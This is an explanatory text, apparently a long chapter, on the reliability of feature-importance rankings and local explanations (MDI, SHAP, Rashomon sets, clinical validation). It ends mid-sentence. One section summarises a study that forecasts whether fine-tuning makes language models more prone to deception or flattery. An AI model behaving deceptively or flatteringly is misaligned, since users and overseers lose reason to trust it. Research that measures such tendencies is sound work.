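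- **Interactions.** In the earlier example of two coin tosses that determine the class only together, a logistic regression without a product term gives both tosses a coefficient of zero, although both can have a high MDI in a forest.

A researcher can check for curved effects or interactions by adding a squared term or a product term to the logistic regression and seeing whether its predictions improve. If they do, comparing the rankings has helped uncover a pattern in the data that neither ranking shows on its own.

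### Rankings of software defect models

Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Hassan (2018) measured how often the two kinds of model agree in *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on Defect Models*. Their models predict which parts of a program contain bugs, using features such as the number of lines of code. They selected 15 public datasets in which the models were reasonably accurate and some strongly predictive features were correlated. They ranked the forest's features by MDI and by permutation importance, and the logistic regression's features by test statistics instead of coefficients. Most of these were Type II statistics, which measure what a feature adds to a model that already contains all the others.

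With all features included, MDI and the Type II chi-square statistic did not rank the same feature first in any of the 15 datasets. Even different Type II statistics for the logistic regression agreed on the top feature in only 27% to 40% of datasets.

Jiarpakdee and colleagues then removed correlated features by keeping one from each group with correlations above 0.7, then dropping any that the remaining features could still predict well. The AUC fell by less than 5 percentage points. MDI and the chi-square statistic now had the same top feature in 47% of datasets, and the Type II statistics agreed with each other in 87% to 100%.

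The study's main figure for agreement between methods is also 87% to 100%, but this weaker measure is the share of datasets in which two methods had at least one of their top three features in common. With ten features remaining, as is roughly true of many of these datasets, two random orders would share at least one 71% of the time. The 47% agreement on the top feature is better evidence, because two random orders of ten features would agree on it only 10% of the time. Even so, the methods ranked different features first in more than half of the datasets.

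Removing features also automatically creates some agreement between the rankings. If a dataset has two nearly identical measures of program size and the researcher deletes one, both rankings can include only the other. Jiarpakdee and colleagues sensibly kept the feature that was simplest to calculate or interpret, but the resulting agreement is not evidence that this feature matters more than the deleted one.

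The study also found that researchers should not use rankings based on Type I statistics for this purpose. These statistics, the default for this analysis in the statistical software R, credit each feature only with what it adds to the features listed before it. In a model with five correlated features, the number of lines of code received 98% of the total importance when it was listed first in the formula and 2% when it was listed last. Its share of the total MDI was 24% in one case and 22% in the other.

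### Different leading features for the same patients

Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) gives a medical example of disagreement. The data record 19 features for each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Breiman refers to the features only by number. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Hepatitis* (1988) lists their names, but each number is one higher there because the list counts the class as the first entry.

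Breiman ranked the logistic regression's features by the coefficient divided by its standard error, and the top two were anorexia (loss of appetite) and spiders (small spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin). The random forest ranked ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and albumin (a blood protein made by the liver) highest. The forest ranking used permutation importance, so the example does not test impurity importance (MDI).

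Breiman then fitted models to the leading features alone. The table gives the error rates, most of which are averages over 100 runs that each held back a random 10% of the patients.

| Model | Features | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | none | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | anorexia and spiders | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | ascites | 15.7% |
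| Logistic regression | albumin | 19.3% |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | ascites | 14.3% |
| Random forest | albumin | 14.3% |

The top two features in the logistic ranking predicted worse than assuming that everyone survives. A logistic regression on ascites alone performed better than one on all 19 features. This suggests that the full regression had overfitted, which is plausible with fewer than two deaths per feature.

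Ascites and albumin are highly correlated, and a forest with both did no better than a forest with one. But correlation does not seem to explain why the logistic regression did not rank them highly, because deleting either one had little effect on its results. The choice of importance measure does not explain it either, because neither feature was in the top three when Breiman calculated permutation importance for the logistic regression.

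Breiman concludes that more accurate models give more reliable information about the data. The tests of single features support this here, but the sample is so small that the gap between error rates of 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients.

An earlier analysis of these patients had selected malaise, ascites, bilirubin and histology as predictors. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron ran a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples, and none of the four appeared in more than 60% of them. Breiman attributed this to ascites and albumin replacing each other, so that each appeared in less than half the samples. Efron replied in a published comment that one or the other appeared in 60% of the samples, and histology in 59%. Histology was thus selected almost as often as the pair, although neither of Breiman's rankings put it in the top two.

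### Many good models, many rankings

Two rankings are a small sample of those the same data could support, because many different models can fit the data about equally well. Breiman calls this the Rashomon effect. With 30 features, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Each model gives a different set of important features. Breiman also found that removing a random 2% to 3% of the training cases could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error.

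Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the whole range of importance among good models, which they call model class reliance. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance.
2. Find the models in the class whose error exceeds that of the reference model by no more than the tolerance. These form the Rashomon set.
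3. For each of them, divide the error after scrambling the feature by the error before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error.
4. Report the lowest and highest ratios.

If the lowest ratio is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the highest is close to 1, none relies on it much. Checking every model would take too long for most classes, so Fisher and colleagues calculate bounds on the lowest and highest ratios.

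The range can miss the importance of information that two columns share. If a dataset has two identical creatinine columns, one good model can put all the weight on the first and another can put it all on the second, so the lowest ratio is 1 for both. A good model may still need one of the two, and a researcher would have to scramble both columns together to find out.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they studied a flexible class of models that predict its scores. They concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one good model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

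The range of a feature's importance across good models can be unstable. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial dataset of 124 cases. The number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand across samples. On a scale where 0 means no importance, one feature's range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another, so a researcher would call the feature optional or essential depending on the sample.

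Their alternative combines resampling with the search for all good models:

1. Draw many bootstrap samples from the data.
2. Find every good model for each sample.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in each of these models.
4. For each sample, record the share of good models in which the importance is below any given value, then average these shares over the samples.

The method produces a distribution of importance for each feature, from which a researcher can calculate a median, an interval or the probability that the importance is above zero. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), an overview of this research, notes that the method works with almost any importance measure.

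In four simulated problems, the new method separated all useful features from all useless ones. Several simpler methods did too, including the forest's impurity importance when Donnelly and colleagues took its median over 500 bootstrap samples. The new method had better intervals, which contained the true importance in new datasets 95% of the time. For at least one feature, the simpler methods' intervals almost never contained it.

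Donnelly and colleagues also looked for genes that predict whether an infected cell has a high HIV load, using 14,614 cells and 100 features. The gene LINC00486, which nobody had linked to HIV before, had the highest probability of an importance above zero, at 78.4%. Model class reliance could not have singled out this gene, because its range for the gene included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. About a fifth of the importance distribution is at or below zero, so Donnelly and colleagues overstate the result when they call it strong evidence that good models need the gene. The cells were originally collected from only two donors, and resampling cells cannot show how much the result would vary between people.

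The method requires a complete list of good models. In 2023, researchers could compute that list for only a few classes of model, including small decision trees and generalised linear models such as logistic regression. They can't yet apply the method directly to a full random forest.

### Checks to publish with a ranking

A simpler check works with any model. The researcher repeats the whole analysis, including any feature selection, on many bootstrap samples and reports an interval for each feature's score and rank. If the cases come in groups, such as several admissions of the same patient, the researcher should resample whole groups. The researcher should also refit the model with features removed one at a time, and with each set of correlated features removed together.

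Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, published such checks for a logistic regression with four features. The model predicts whether fine-tuning (further training) on a given dataset will make a language model more prone to a given failure, such as deception or flattery. The features are:

- **Base rate:** how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- **Specific push:** a score for how coherently the dataset encourages this failure.
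- **Broad push:** the dataset's highest such score for any failure.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the language model showed this failure before fine-tuning.

The table shows how the checks compare. With all four features, the AUC on new datasets and stronger language models was 0.797.

| Feature | Standardised coefficient | Ordinary p-value | p-value allowing for clustering | Test AUC without the feature |
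|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad push | 2.81 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.00002 | 0.809 |
| Base rate | 0.97 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 0.000002 | 0.655 |
| Specific push | −0.79 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.802 |
| Prior tendency | −0.19 | 0.003 | 0.086 | 0.782 |

The ordinary p-values treat the 2,336 training cases as independent, but they involve only 20 datasets, and cases with the same dataset tend to have similar outcomes. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for the prior tendency included zero. The feature may still help slightly, since the test AUC was 0.015 lower without it, but that difference is smaller than the AUC's standard error.

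The drop-one tests also change the order of the top features. Broad push has by far the largest coefficient, yet leaving it out slightly improved the test AUC. The specific push can take its place because the two have a correlation of 0.97. Leaving out both lowered the AUC to 0.736, so the model needs one of them. The negative coefficient of the specific push is a side effect of this correlation. When Chen and colleagues prohibited negative coefficients, the feature's weight became zero and the predictions were no worse.

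Base rate ranks first in the drop-one tests and reaches an AUC of 0.713 on its own. However, for a given failure it has the same value for every dataset, so a developer can't use it to tell which of two datasets is more likely to cause deception.

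## From a global ranking to the explanation of one prediction

A feature ranking can pass every check on a dataset and still be the wrong explanation of the prediction for a particular patient. The features that matter most on average may contribute nothing to that prediction, and a low-ranked feature may account for nearly all of it.

### Contributions in a logistic regression

In a logistic regression, a feature's contribution to one patient's log-odds is its coefficient times the distance between the patient's value and a reference value:

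contribution = b × (x − reference)

The contributions add up to the difference in log-odds between the patient and someone with the reference value on every feature. If the reference is the average and the analyst treats the features as independent, they are the SHAP values of the log-odds.

In the invented hospital model, the standardised coefficients ranked age first (0.60), creatinine second (0.35) and the rare diagnosis flag last (0.17). Suppose a patient of average age has the flag, whose mean is 0.02, and a creatinine value 0.2 mg/dL above the mean. Relative to the average, age adds nothing to the patient's log-odds, creatinine adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the flag adds 1.2 × (1 − 0.02) = 1.18. The flag accounts for nearly 90% of the patient's difference from the average log-odds.

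This patient is typical of those with the diagnosis. Age contributes more than 1.18 in absolute value only when a patient is over 29 years from the average age, about two standard deviations. If age is normally distributed and unrelated to the flag, the flag outweighs age for about 95% of the patients who have it. The flag contributes only −0.02 for the 98% of patients without it, so the global order is a better guide for them.

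The answer also depends on the reference values. The table assumes an average age of 60 and an average creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, and the patient is 60 with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL.

| Reference | Age | Creatinine | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient | 0 | 0.14 | 1.18 |
| Zero on every feature | 2.40 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| 40-year-old without the diagnosis, creatinine 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.20 |
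| 75-year-old with the diagnosis, creatinine 1.0 | −0.60 | 0.14 | 0 |

Every row has the same predicted risk but a different comparison. A doctor who wonders why this patient has a lower risk than an older patient with the same disease needs the last row, where the flag contributes nothing. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the explanation.

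*Local MDI+* describes a feature's contribution in a linear model as coefficient times value, which implies a reference value of zero. This is harmless if the analyst has first subtracted each feature's mean. Otherwise, the patient is compared with someone whose age and creatinine are both zero. A zero reference can also bring back the dependence on units. A body temperature of 37 °C would contribute 48% more after conversion to Fahrenheit, because the two scales have different zero points. Using each feature's average as the reference removes this dependence.

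Contributions also reflect the model's mistakes. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used the real features of 14,407 Americans to simulate a risk that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more U-shaped, an L1-penalised logistic regression increasingly used irrelevant features to fit the curve, so the SHAP values gave credit to features that had no effect on the risk. Gradient boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors, used only age and body mass index.

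### Opposite effects in a forest

A logistic regression without product terms applies the same coefficients to every case, but in a random forest even the direction of a feature's effect can vary from case to case.

In the earlier tree grown on 100 patients, 10 of the 50 without fever were ill. Suppose the tree also splits this group by age, and 2 of 25 older patients and 8 of 25 younger ones are ill. Being older raises the predicted risk from 80% to 93% for patients with fever, but lowers it from 20% to 8% for patients without fever. The MDI of age rises from 0.027 to 0.041, because both splits add to it.

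Lundberg and colleagues found a milder version in real data on deaths over about twenty years. A systolic blood pressure of 180 mmHg raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. They also found that some laboratory values had low global importance but were extremely important for a few individuals, much like the diagnosis flag.

### Following one case through the trees

Ando Saabas described a simple way to explain one prediction of a forest in the blog post *Why model interpretation?*. For a classifier, it works as follows:

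1. For every node of a tree, store the share of positive training cases.
2. Follow the case from the root to its leaf.
3. At each split, credit the change in the share to the feature used for that split.
4. Add up the changes for each feature and average them over the trees.

The forest's predicted probability equals the average share at the roots plus all the contributions. In the original fever tree, an older patient with fever goes from 50% at the root to 80% and then to 93.3%, so fever contributes +0.30 and age +0.133. Li and colleagues used these contributions when they rewrote MDI as a covariance. The method appeared at about the same time in academic work, including *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013).

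A feature's contribution to a prediction depends on the case's other feature values. One reader of the post compared two houses that differed only in living area and found that the number of rooms contributed −96 to one predicted price and −44 to the other. Saabas replied that a different value at the root can send a case into a branch that uses entirely different features.

The method also depends on the order of the splits. Suppose a disease occurs only in patients with both fever and a cough, and all four combinations of the symptoms are equally common. For a patient with both symptoms, a tree that splits on fever first raises the predicted probability from 0.25 to 0.50 and then to 1, so fever gets +0.25 and the cough +0.50. If the tree splits on the cough first, the two scores swap, although the predictions are identical. Lundberg and colleagues showed that this bias towards later splits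 can even make a feature's contribution fall when someone changes the model to rely on it more.

### TreeSHAP

SHAP values remove the dependence on order by averaging over all orders in which features can be added. In the example, each symptom gets 0.25 in one order and 0.50 in the other, so both have a SHAP value of 0.375.

The calculation requires the expected prediction when only some features are known. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm can compute this from the tree itself. When a split uses an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by their numbers of training cases. If only the older patient's age is known, the algorithm gives equal weight to the 20% risk for patients without fever and the 93.3% risk for older patients with fever, so the expected risk is 56.7%. Age adds 6.7 percentage points when it comes first and 13.3 when it comes second.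 Its SHAP value is the average, 0.10. Fever has a SHAP value of 0.33.

The number of possible feature orders grows factorially with the number of features, but TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly. For a kidney dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably precise values.

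They also proved that, among methods whose contributions add up to the prediction, only Shapley values satisfy two further conditions. A feature's contribution must not fall when the model relies more on that feature, and a feature that never changes the expected prediction must get zero. These conditions govern how TreeSHAP divides up a prediction, but they don't prevent it from crediting a useless feature that the forest has overfitted.

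### Local MDI

Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, follow the same path as Saabas but record the change in impurity:

local MDI = (1/T) Σ over trees Σ over nodes on the case's path split on the feature [G(node) − G(next node on the path)]

The average of the local scores over the training cases is the ordinary MDI. In the fever tree, the age split changes the Gini index from 0.32 to 0.124 for the 30 older patients with fever and to 0.48 for the 20 younger ones. Their local scores are therefore 0.196 and −0.16, and the global score is (30 × 0.196 − 20 × 0.16) / 100 ≈ 0.027.

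| Patient | Predicted risk | Path decomposition: fever, age | TreeSHAP: fever, age | Local MDI: fever, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, fever | 93% | +0.30, +0.13 | +0.33, +0.10 | 0.18, 0.20 |
| Younger, fever | 60% | +0.30, −0.20 | +0.25, −0.15 | 0.18, −0.16 |
| Older, no fever | 20% | −0.30, 0 | −0.33, +0.03 | 0.18, 0 |

Local MDI measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome, which makes it unsuitable for explaining to a patient what raised their risk. Fever scores 0.18 for patients with and without it, because knowing whether a patient has a fever makes the outcome more certain in both cases. TreeSHAP gives the older patient without fever a small contribution from age, even though that patient's path never tests age, because age affects the prediction in the ordering where it is revealed before fever.

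Sutera and colleagues also proved that global and local MDI are both Shapley values under the conditions that Louppe and colleagues assumed in 2013. These include purely random splits, categorical features, entropy as the impurity measure and unlimited data. Under these conditions, local MDI divides the reduction in uncertainty for one case among its features. A standard forest does not meet them. When it compares several candidate features at each node, two features that contribute equally may get different scores, so the theorem does little to justify an ordinary MDI ranking.

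In practice, the local methods can give similar scores. On small images of digits, Sutera and colleagues found average correlations near 1 between the absolute scores from local MDI, path decomposition and TreeSHAP. All three methods explained the same forest, so their scores could agree even where the forest was wrong.

### Local MDI+ and its tests

*Local MDI+* (2025) tries to reduce those mistakes by refitting each tree as a linear model:

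1. Turn every split into a column that shows whether a case went left, went right or never reached the node.
2. Add the original values of the features, so that the model can represent smooth effects.
3. Fit a penalised linear or logistic regression to these columns, using both the training cases of the tree and its out-of-bag cases.
4. For one case, multiply each column by its coefficient and add up the products that belong to the same feature.
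5. Average over the trees and rank the features by absolute value.

The main test used 12 datasets. For every training case, the researchers kept only the features that a method ranked highest for that case and replaced the others with their average values. They then trained a new forest on the altered data and measured its performance on the original test set. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best, and its running time with fully grown trees on a dataset with 81 features.

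| Method | Rank, keeping 10% of features | Rank, keeping 40% | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.25 | 1.08 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 2.17 | 2.33 | 0.257 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.091 |
| Local MDI | 3.75 | 3.50 | 0.001 |

Local MDI+ also chose features the most consistently across five forests that differed only in their random seeds. In a simulation with 100 features, 50 were correlated with each other, including all six informative ones. When the correlation was strong, the other three methods ranked independent, uninformative features above the informative ones. Local MDI+ still ranked the informative features highest at a correlation of 0.99.

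These tests measure how well a method finds features that predict the outcome, not how well it explains a given forest's prediction. Local MDI+ takes its scores from newly fitted regressions, so they need not add up to the forest's own prediction. TreeSHAP is the better choice for a hospital that wants to know why its forest gave a patient a risk of 60%. Local MDI+ has better evidence for identifying which measurements are informative about similar patients.

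### Finding the rules that apply to one case

None of these tests proves that a local method finds the right features. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, first posted in December 2025, gives such a proof for a method called LocalLSSFind. The proof assumes that the outcome is a sum of threshold rules, such as an increase in risk for people who are both under 30 and have more than three prior offences. LocalLSSFind aims to find the rules that hold for one case, including whether a high or a low value of each feature matters.

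The method looks for combinations of features and directions that often occur together on paths through the trees, counting only splits that reduce impurity by at least a set amount. It keeps the combinations that are common both on random paths through the whole forest and on the paths the case takes. With enough data, the result is exactly the set of rules that apply to the case.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The features must be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, no feature may appear in two rules, and every tree must be trained on the full dataset without resampling. The number of candidate features per node must also grow in proportion to the total number of features, rather than to its square root as is usual. The proof covers numeric outcomes, though the paper calls an extension to classification straightforward.

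In simulations with 20 features, LocalLSSFind separated rules that applied to a case from rules that did not. TreeSHAP's interaction scores did not separate them, partly because they are defined differently. If a patient has a fever but no cough, a rule that requires both does not apply, but the missing cough lowers the predicted risk and so should get a nonzero SHAP value. LocalLSSFind had trouble with rules with four features. Few training cases share such long paths, and adding the local information sometimes made its ranking worse.

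The paper then applied the method to a forest that predicts whether the COMPAS score rates a defendant as high risk for violent reoffending. The data covered 3,373 defendants in Florida. The forest's MDI was 202.5 for prior offences and 196.6 for age, so the two were almost equally important globally. Two defendants had the same predicted probability of a high score, 84%. The method attributed the prediction to prior offences for a 35-year-old woman who had thirteen, and to the combination of prior offences and youth for a 23-year-old man who had four.

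The global ranking could not have distinguished these two explanations. However, real defendants' ages and prior offences are neither independent nor evenly spread, so the proof does not guarantee that either explanation is right.

### How firm one patient's ranking is

A local ranking can also depend on very few training cases. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues measure this in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (October 2026) by adding a few imaginary patients of unknown class to the leaves. In the fever tree, 12 of the 20 younger patients with fever were ill. With two more patients in that leaf, the share who are ill could range from 12/22 (55%) to 14/22 (64%). A SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so the method can calculate its minimum and maximum without retraining the model.

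For one patient whom a decision tree classified as not diabetic, glucose had an absolute SHAP value of 0.137 and body mass index 0.130. Placing two imaginary patients as unfavourably as possible gave intervals of 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. These intervals overlap, so this test cannot confirm which feature ranked first. Both were clearly above the interval for age, 0.053 to 0.073. When Zhu and colleagues averaged over random placements instead, the intervals for glucose and body mass index no longer overlapped.

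They compared the intervals with the variation in SHAP values over 100 models retrained on bootstrap samples. The two methods gave similar rankings of the features' uncertainty for random forests, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.92 on four datasets, but much less similar rankings for single trees (0.36 to 0.57). The intervals keep every split fixed, while retraining a single tree can change its whole structure.

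Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the intervals reduce the bias towards features with many distinct values. They used the same design as Li and colleagues, 50 features with between 2 and 51 distinct values each, but with 2,000 cases. They scored each feature by its average absolute SHAP value, or by the smallest absolute value in each interval. The AUC again measures how well the scores separate informative features from useless ones.

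| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP values | 0.82 |
| Smallest value in the interval | 0.83 |
| SHAP values corrected with out-of-bag cases | 0.85 |

An improvement of 0.01 over five repetitions is negligible. Two extra patients cannot undo a chance split that the tree has already made, but out-of-bag cases can show that the split does not work on other patients. The intervals are more useful for showing when one patient's leading features are too close to rank.

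### What stands in for an absent feature

To calculate a SHAP value, software has to predict with some features missing, and it needs a rule for filling them in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this choice often the most consequential one in the method. The two main rules are:

- **Interventional:** draw the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features.
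- **Conditional:** draw them from cases that resemble this one on the known features.

They agree if the features are independent but can differ greatly if the features are dependent. In the earlier example of a dataset with two copies of the creatinine column, many pairs of weights gave the same predictions. The table shows the SHAP values of the two copies for a patient whose creatinine is 1 mg/dL above average.

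| Weights of the two copies | Interventional SHAP values | Conditional SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| 0.7 and 0 | 0.70 and 0 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| 5.7 and −5.0 | 5.70 and −5.00 | 0.35 and 0.35 |

Interventional values show how the model uses its columns, but they rely on predictions for nonexistent patients whose two creatinine values disagree. Conditional values avoid such patients but credit a column that the model ignores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports opposite recommendations about which to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer interventional values for almost all purposes, because conditional ones confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional ones can be implausibly large when features are highly correlated. Interventional values seem right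 for finding faults in a model. Despite their name, they do not estimate what a treatment would do, because computing them changes only the model's inputs.

*RelShap* (2026) lists other options, such as drawing the missing values according to a causal diagram or only from realistic combinations. It also warns that the conditional rule can introduce error, because software has to estimate how the features depend on each other. No option removes all of these problems, and suppressors get credit under both main rules.

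The 2019 version of TreeSHAP weighted the branches of the tree by default, as in the fever example. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases use the interventional rule by default. Two papers that report TreeSHAP values without stating the setting may therefore be reporting different quantities.

### Averaging SHAP values into a ranking

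Researchers often turn SHAP values back into a global ranking by averaging their absolute values over all cases. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, a study of children with sepsis, ranks its features this way.

In the hospital model, if age and creatinine are normally distributed, the average absolute contributions are about 0.48 for age, 0.28 for creatinine and 0.05 for the flag. The flag is last again, with about a tenth of age's score, compared with 28% when using standardised coefficients. An average of absolute values gives even less weight to rare, large contributions than a standard deviation does. It also removes the direction of each effect.

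*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the common practice of dropping features with small averages. Dropping the flag would barely affect most patients, but for some patients who have the diagnosis, it would lower the predicted risk from 27% to about 10%.

Lundberg and colleagues recommend plotting one dot per person instead of a single bar, so that rare large effects stay visible. The sepsis study includes such a plot next to its bar chart.

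### Contributions and possible changes

A feature can contribute heavily to a prediction without offering a way to change the decision. Suppose the average patient in the hospital model has a predicted risk of 10%, and the hospital issues an alert above 25%. The 60-year-old patient with the flag has a risk of 29%. The flag contributes most, but nobody can remove the diagnosis. Creatinine contributes only 0.14. Lowering it to the average would leave the risk at 26%, but lowering it further, to 0.88 mg/dL, would cancel the alert. The patient's list of contributions does not show this because it doesn't include the alert threshold or how far each feature can change.

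In other models, no single change is enough to alter the prediction. Suppose a classifier predicts disease if either of two tests is positive, and a patient is positive on both. Both tests get the same SHAP value, but reversing only one result would leave the prediction unchanged.

Counterfactual explanations look for a small change to a case that would alter its predicted class. *Local MDI+* notes that the smallest such change may involve impossible feature values. The method therefore searches the training data for a real case with a different prediction and similar importance scores. On a dataset of spam messages, the cases found with Local MDI+ were an average distance of 15.2 from the original, compared with 19.8 for those found with TreeSHAP.

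A counterfactual still describes only the classifier, so it cannot show whether a treatment that lowers creatinine would make the patient safer.

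## What it takes to validate an explanation for clinical use

A correct explanation of a classifier's prediction can still mislead the doctor who reads it. Researchers can test an explanation in four ways before anyone relies on it in patient care, but each test leaves some questions unanswered.

| Test | What passing shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation matches the model's computation | The model uses its features in this way | The model may have learned a leak or a side effect of treatment |
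| It recurs in new samples and other hospitals | It is not an accident of one dataset | The hospitals may share the same habits of care and recording |
| It agrees with established medical knowledge | Doctors see nothing obviously wrong with it | A flawed model may also put familiar risk factors first |
| Clinicians who see it make better decisions | It helps clinicians like these with this task | It may persuade them in situations that the experiment left out |

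### Checks against the model and in other hospitals

Checking whether an explanation matches a model's computation requires only the model. In the invented hospital model, creatinine contributed 0.14 to the log-odds of the 60-year-old patient with the rare diagnosis. Setting that patient's creatinine to the average lowers the log-odds by exactly 0.14, so the explanation accurately describes the model's computation.

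This substitution does not work when features interact. In the example of a disease that requires both fever and a cough, each symptom had a SHAP value of 0.375, but removing either one would lower the predicted probability from 1 to 0. To check a SHAP value, the researcher instead has to recalculate the average change in the prediction over all orders in which the features can be added. The forest does not use MDI scores to calculate predictions, so the researcher needs a separate check of whether its predictions depend on a feature, such as shuffling that feature's values. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, warns that explanations computed after training only approximate the model and can be unstable.

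To test whether an explanation recurs, a researcher must decide whether to reapply the same model or fit a new one. Applying the same logistic regression in a second hospital can't test its coefficients, because they stay the same. The researcher has to fit a new model to the second hospital's patients and compare the two sets of coefficients. SHAP values do change when the same model is applied to new patients, but the change may only mean that the patients differ.

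An explanation method can also be more reliable in one hospital than in another. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* tested a system that rates surgeons' skill from video and explains its ratings. The researchers compared the reliability of the explanations for two groups of surgeons, who operated on prostates of different sizes. In the hospital that supplied the training data, reliability was 0.54 for the first group and 0.47 for the second. In a second hospital, it was 0.63 for both. In a third, the explanations were more reliable for the second group, at 0.63 compared with 0.58 for the first.

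Recurrence is good evidence against overfitting, but a leak such as the palliative care code would probably recur too.

### Why agreement with medical knowledge is weak evidence

Researchers most often defend a feature ranking by saying it fits what doctors already know. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) makes this argument for a SHAP ranking and reports that ten doctors rated the plot of the ranking 4.5 out of 5. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, one clinician approved of a SHAP explanation because it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance."

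Flawed models usually pass this test too. Suppose that 95% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones put familiar risk factors first. A doctor's agreement with the ranking then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises a probability of 50% to only 54%. Disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.20, which lowers the same 50% to 20%. At these rates, a doctor's objection is much stronger evidence than a doctor's approval.

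Familiar factors easily rank first, partly because researchers choose the features on medical grounds. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) predicted how patients with advanced lung cancer would fare on immunotherapy. Their clinical features included general fitness, smoking, the sites of metastases and a few blood markers. SHAP ranked poor fitness and metastases in the bone, liver and brain among the most important. The researchers describe this as consistent with established prognostic factors, but almost any order of these features would have looked reasonable.

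The model did much worse on patients from Chicago than on test patients from the original hospitals. Its AUC for survival at two years fell from 0.74 to 0.60. For whether the cancer would shrink or at least stop growing, the AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.62 that includes the 0.5 expected by chance. Prelaj and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to differences between the patient populations, but nobody could have predicted it from the ranking.

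Seeing an explanation can also change clinicians' opinions. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians to list the five features that best showed why a hospital patient was at high risk of deterioration. The participants then saw three kinds of explanation in random order and could revise their lists after each one. An explanation that scored each feature's contribution changed an average of 0.81 places on the list, compared with 0.68 for a rule and 0.54 for a counterfactual. If researchers ask clinicians to approve a feature ranking only after showing it to them, some of the agreement may come from having seen the ranking.

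A surprising result needs investigation before anyone accepts or rejects it, because its cause can't be determined from the ranking alone. It may come from the importance measure, as when random forests ranked tumour stage low in bladder cancer, or it may be a real discovery or an effect of how doctors treated the patients. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is suitably cautious about its SHAP explanations. Five clinicians gave them average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60 out of 5, but the paper does not treat these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit and warns that the feature ranking may change from sample to sample.

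### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project compared methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained where this rule came from and built a new model on some of the same data.

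Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Suppose their risk of death is 6% in intensive care but would be 20% at home, while other patients have an average risk of 11%. The records show only the 6%. A model that learns this number correctly predicts what happens under the usual care, but a hospital that used the model to send patients with asthma home would expose them to the 20% risk.

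The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see the negative coefficient and change it to zero or a positive number. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, for example by retraining without those patients, but they worried about similar errors they could not see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective.

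For the new model, Caruana and colleagues used 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, and 46 features. They replaced the straight lines of logistic regression with curves and added terms for pairs of features:

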